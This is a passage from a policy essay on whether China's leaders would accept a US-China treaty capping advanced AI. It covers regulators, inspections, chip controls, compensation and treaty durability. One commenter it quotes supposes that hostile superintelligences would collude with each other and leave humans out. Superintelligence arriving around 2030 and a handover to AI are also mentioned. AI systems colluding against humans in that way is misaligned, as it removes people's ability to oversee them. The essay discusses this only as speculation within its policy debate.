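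There is still a good argument for starting with a filter. As a third reader noted, nobody can take research back once it is public. Governments that begin by publishing a little can publish more later.

### Inspectors who answer to the party

A Narrow Path, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most powerful models for 20 years. It relies on national regulators with enough independence from politicians to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. The 2025 essay mentioned at the start tested the proposal against Chinese politics and concluded that no Chinese regulator could have such independence, because the central government, local governments and well-connected companies would all pressure it. Small favours, such as an under-reported training run, could add up until a company was close to superintelligence.

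One of the essay's examples is electricity. China created a separate regulator for it in 2003, but the planning commission kept control of prices, and the government abolished the regulator ten years later.

The essay recommends asking for competence, openness to checks and supervision from above instead of independence. Its model is the oversight of civil nuclear power in China, which by most accounts works well. Two Chinese bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, oversee the industry from inside party-led ministries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections alongside them.

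The party would find this arrangement much easier to accept than an independent regulator, because it would still appoint everyone on the Chinese side. But AI would be harder to regulate this way than nuclear power, for two reasons. First, a reactor accident would harm the party at home, so a regulator who enforces safety rules is usually doing what his superiors want. But if China's leaders decided to break a ceiling on AI, a regulator who enforced it would be defying them. Second, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which civilian plants to offer for IAEA inspection and leaves out military sites. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not cover the data centres that worry Washington most.

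American negotiators might still accept party-appointed inspectors if the United States could check the measurements itself, for example with sealed equipment that both sides had built. It would then matter less who employed the inspectors.

Local officials are a separate problem, which central control could help solve. During China's campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton yarn into air sensors. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. The essay suggests that a treaty could offer equipment and training to local governments, so that foreigners could monitor them without openly expressing distrust. It also suggests using the party committees inside companies to enforce the rules,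 which Xi might like because it would give him another channel of control. But the essay expresses doubt about strengthening the centre, because the same officials could organise the cheating if Beijing changed its mind.

### Chips and a place near the frontier

Relief from American chip controls would divide the Chinese side. AI companies want Nvidia's chips now, but Huawei, SMIC and the ministries behind them want Chinese customers to buy Chinese chips. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that the leaders support the second group, which would value chipmaking machines much more than chips.

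American negotiators would rather sell China chips than chipmaking machines, because a China that buys American chips still depends on the United States, which can stop selling them. The essay on A Narrow Path expects China's reasons to stay in a treaty to weaken as it learns to make its own chips, so supplying the machines would be far riskier. The essay suggests selling advanced chips with built-in controls, but that may not appeal to Beijing either. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer accusations that one of its chips had a backdoor.

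Selling chips openly would at least make them easier to count. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could ruin a deal that both governments wanted, because China could not account for its own chips and the Americans would assume it was hiding them. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. Easing the controls is also one of the few concessions that a powerful American lobby supports. Nvidia has campaigned hard for looser controls, with some success.

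A guaranteed place near the frontier would satisfy more groups in Beijing, including companies that want to compete and generals who fear American weapons. Plan A comes close to offering one. Forethought reports that the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent, so the American share falls from ten times China's to less than twice China's.

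Forethought fears that China could win the race that would follow if the deal failed, and it would like to see versions that preserve more of the present balance. But Friedman expects Beijing to see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as another way of containing China. Together, these objections may leave no terms that both governments would sign. Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps some of its lead in chips.

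The disagreement also affects which treaty is safest. Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, because a breakdown would then be less explosive. The freeze would hold China at about a tenth of America's computing power. Japan accepted a fixed ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three battleships for every five American ones. Many of its naval officers never forgave the politicians who agreed to it, and in 1934 Japan announced that it was leaving. Xi could silence such officers more easily than Japan's civilian governments could, but accepting a fixed ratio would give them a good argument against him.

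### Paying the people who lose

Some of the groups that would lose from a treaty would be fairly easy to satisfy. A province that had borrowed to build data centres could sell them to the central government. The industry ministry could be given the power to issue chip licences, and companies that gave up open-weight models could get the first licences. China would pay for these measures itself, and Washington would have little reason to object.

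The army would be harder to compensate. The best precedent is the extra nuclear tests that China allowed its weapons scientists before the test ban. An equivalent for AI would let military laboratories finish certain projects before the ceiling took effect. But the laboratories would race during those last months, and the Americans would want the same privilege for theirs. Exempting old military systems would be safer, as long as inspectors could check that nobody was improving them.

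The United States has paid a rival's weapons experts before. In the 1990s it helped fund a centre in Moscow that gave civilian research work to tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists. Russia was nearly bankrupt then, and Congress feared that the scientists would go to work for Iran or North Korea. It is hard to imagine Congress paying Chinese army engineers today, or Xi letting them take the money.

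The more each government fears hidden projects, the more inspection it will demand and the fewer of these concessions it can afford to make.

### Starting with something small

Friedman would begin with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back. These would come with withdrawal periods, outside help in settling disputes and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. He would not try to negotiate Plan A for now, leaving it as a distant possible endpoint. The first four steps in the table are among his suggestions, and the last comes from Plan A. The other columns are judgements.

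| Step | Who in Beijing would mind | What a withdrawal would undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline and advance notices | Almost nobody | Everything except what each side has learned |
| Shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities | Companies with unreleased models | Future tests |
| Managed visits to declared civilian data centres | Security services | Future visits |
| Conditional relief from chip controls | Chinese chipmakers | Future sales, though China keeps the chips it has |
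| Shared ceiling on capabilities | The army and anyone who hopes to win the race | The ceiling, after which a race could start |

The early steps require very little of powerful people, so China's rulers could agree to them without deciding whether they believe in superintelligence. They would also learn from experience whether American visitors spied on them. However, no step is completely reversible, because neither side can give back information it has learned.

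The main objection to small steps is that they take time. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to inspect each other's missile bases until 1987. If superintelligence could arrive around 2030, as *AI 2040* assumes, two governments moving at that pace would still be at the stage of exchanging notices when it did. Kokotajlo has run about 100 war games in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams quite often agreed on a drastic shutdown, but usually too late. Small steps might at least give the two governments working contacts and tested equipment to use if they suddenly wanted a bigger deal.

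The AI Futures Project lists as further work scenarios for plans it considers worse than Plan A but perhaps easier to carry out. It also names several alternatives to Plan A, such as limits on each country's stock of AI chips, a joint international AI project, and regulation that starts within individual countries.

The last of these might suit China's rulers best, because they could copy an American rule without signing anything. Kokotajlo's tentative example is a rule requiring AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The party could impose the same rule on Alibaba and DeepSeek with its own inspectors, and the rule would fit Beijing's wish to see AI used in factories and hospitals. But the Americans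 would have to trust, at least at first, that China was enforcing it.

### The version with more power in it

Several of these concessions win the rulers over by letting them keep or increase their power over citizens. The commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* who asked why China would accept Plan A's privacy rule thought governments would keep or increase their power even if nobody was trying to win the rulers' consent. In the commenter's view, governments asked to carry out a Plan X that spreads power would instead choose X*, an otherwise identical plan that gives them more power.

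The commenter compared this with hoping that, if several hostile superintelligences existed, some would side with humans. The superintelligences would be more likely to make a deal with each other that left humans out, and governments could do the same to their citizens. A well-informed public might prevent this by voting out politicians who chose X*, but the commenter was very pessimistic about that and thought only a complete halt would avoid the problem.

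The argument is strongest for terms that protect a country's citizens from their own government. If China broke a limit on AI capabilities, the United States would be in danger and would object. If China stored its citizens' conversations with AI, no American would be less safe, and the United States might not want to risk the treaty over it. China would have just as little reason to object to U.S. surveillance of Americans. Either government could therefore break the privacy rule at home and expect the other not to object. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries agree least about privacy, which makes this more likely.

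The United States has the same problem. Its government can already demand recorded conversations from AI companies when it has good reason to suspect a crime. Another commenter warned that Plan A would give the government direct access, through the hardware, to data that it could now get only by lying to a company. American courts, newspapers and elections would make X* harder to carry out there than in China, but a president who wanted to do it could cite the treaty as justification.

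Kokotajlo agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default and that resisting this will be very hard, but argued that other paths, such as an unrestricted race, would concentrate it more. Plan A would divide control among several governments, and because the research would be public, it would also be harder for a leader to use AI to seize power. He also told 1a3orn that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. He considers it the best plan proposed so far, except perhaps a halt.

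This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it does not show that governments would choose Plan A over a similar plan with less privacy. A third commenter partly answered this by arguing that European governments would want to use AI for state secrets without being spied on by each other, so they might set up strict joint audits, which could also benefit ordinary customers. 1a3orn doubted that Europe would extend such protection to foreigners.

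The commenter's argument also treats the people who carry out the plan as a single group. In China, X* would let the leader read what his own ministers and generals asked their AI assistants, so many of them would be safer under X and would have a selfish reason to want private AI, at least for themselves. But saying so would be dangerous, because a general who asked for privacy from Xi would have to explain what he wanted to hide.

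### Promises that have to outlast a leader

Even an attractive treaty is of little use to China's rulers if the promises in it end when a leader leaves office. In March 2015, while Iran was negotiating over its nuclear programme, 47 American senators told its rulers in an open letter that the next president could cancel any agreement. President Trump withdrew from the resulting agreement in 2018. Senate approval would make an AI treaty somewhat safer, but presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties too. George W. Bush did so in 2002 with the treaty that limited missile defences.

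Nobody could bind Xi's successor either. An outside tribunal might help settle disputes between the two countries, but 1a3orn suspects that no procedure would be acceptable to both. But China did accept binding rulings when it joined the WTO, and the United States later disabled that system by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until none were left.

Without a guarantor, the two governments could exchange concessions in stages. Suppose the United States delivers chips and China opens data centres in ten rounds. In each round, each side gives up 1 and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. If they exchanged everything at once and China went last, it could keep the chips and save 10 by opening nothing. In rounds, it would save only 1 by cheating and would miss out on a net gain of 1 in every later round. This deters cheating until the last round, when there are no later gains to lose, so the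 exchange should have no fixed end. Plan A is weak on this point because both sides know it leads to a handover to AI around 2040.

A right to withdraw would make signing less frightening, particularly for officials who worry about being blamed if the treaty turned out to be a trap. Arms treaties often let a country leave after three or six months' notice. An AI treaty would have to keep its limits and inspections in force during the notice period. Forethought estimates that if Plan A broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year could be over in a couple of weeks, well within the notice period.

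A treaty could also provide some benefits only while it remains in force. For example, the United States could rent computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips. Kokotajlo points out that Plan A has a similar effect, since with each year it lasts, a breakdown would destroy more data centres and set both economies back further. A new leader in either country would hesitate to cause that. But the more damage leaving would do, the less useful a right to withdraw becomes, and rulers who fear depending on a rival may refuse to sign for that reason.

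These remedies work between countries but do much less for individuals. If Xi promised a commander a good post in return for opening his data centres, the United States could not make Xi keep the promise and would probably never hear of it. Benefits given in advance or to an institution are safer. For example, a ministry that issues chip licences has continuing influence, which the next leader might find useful enough to leave alone, although he could still replace the minister.
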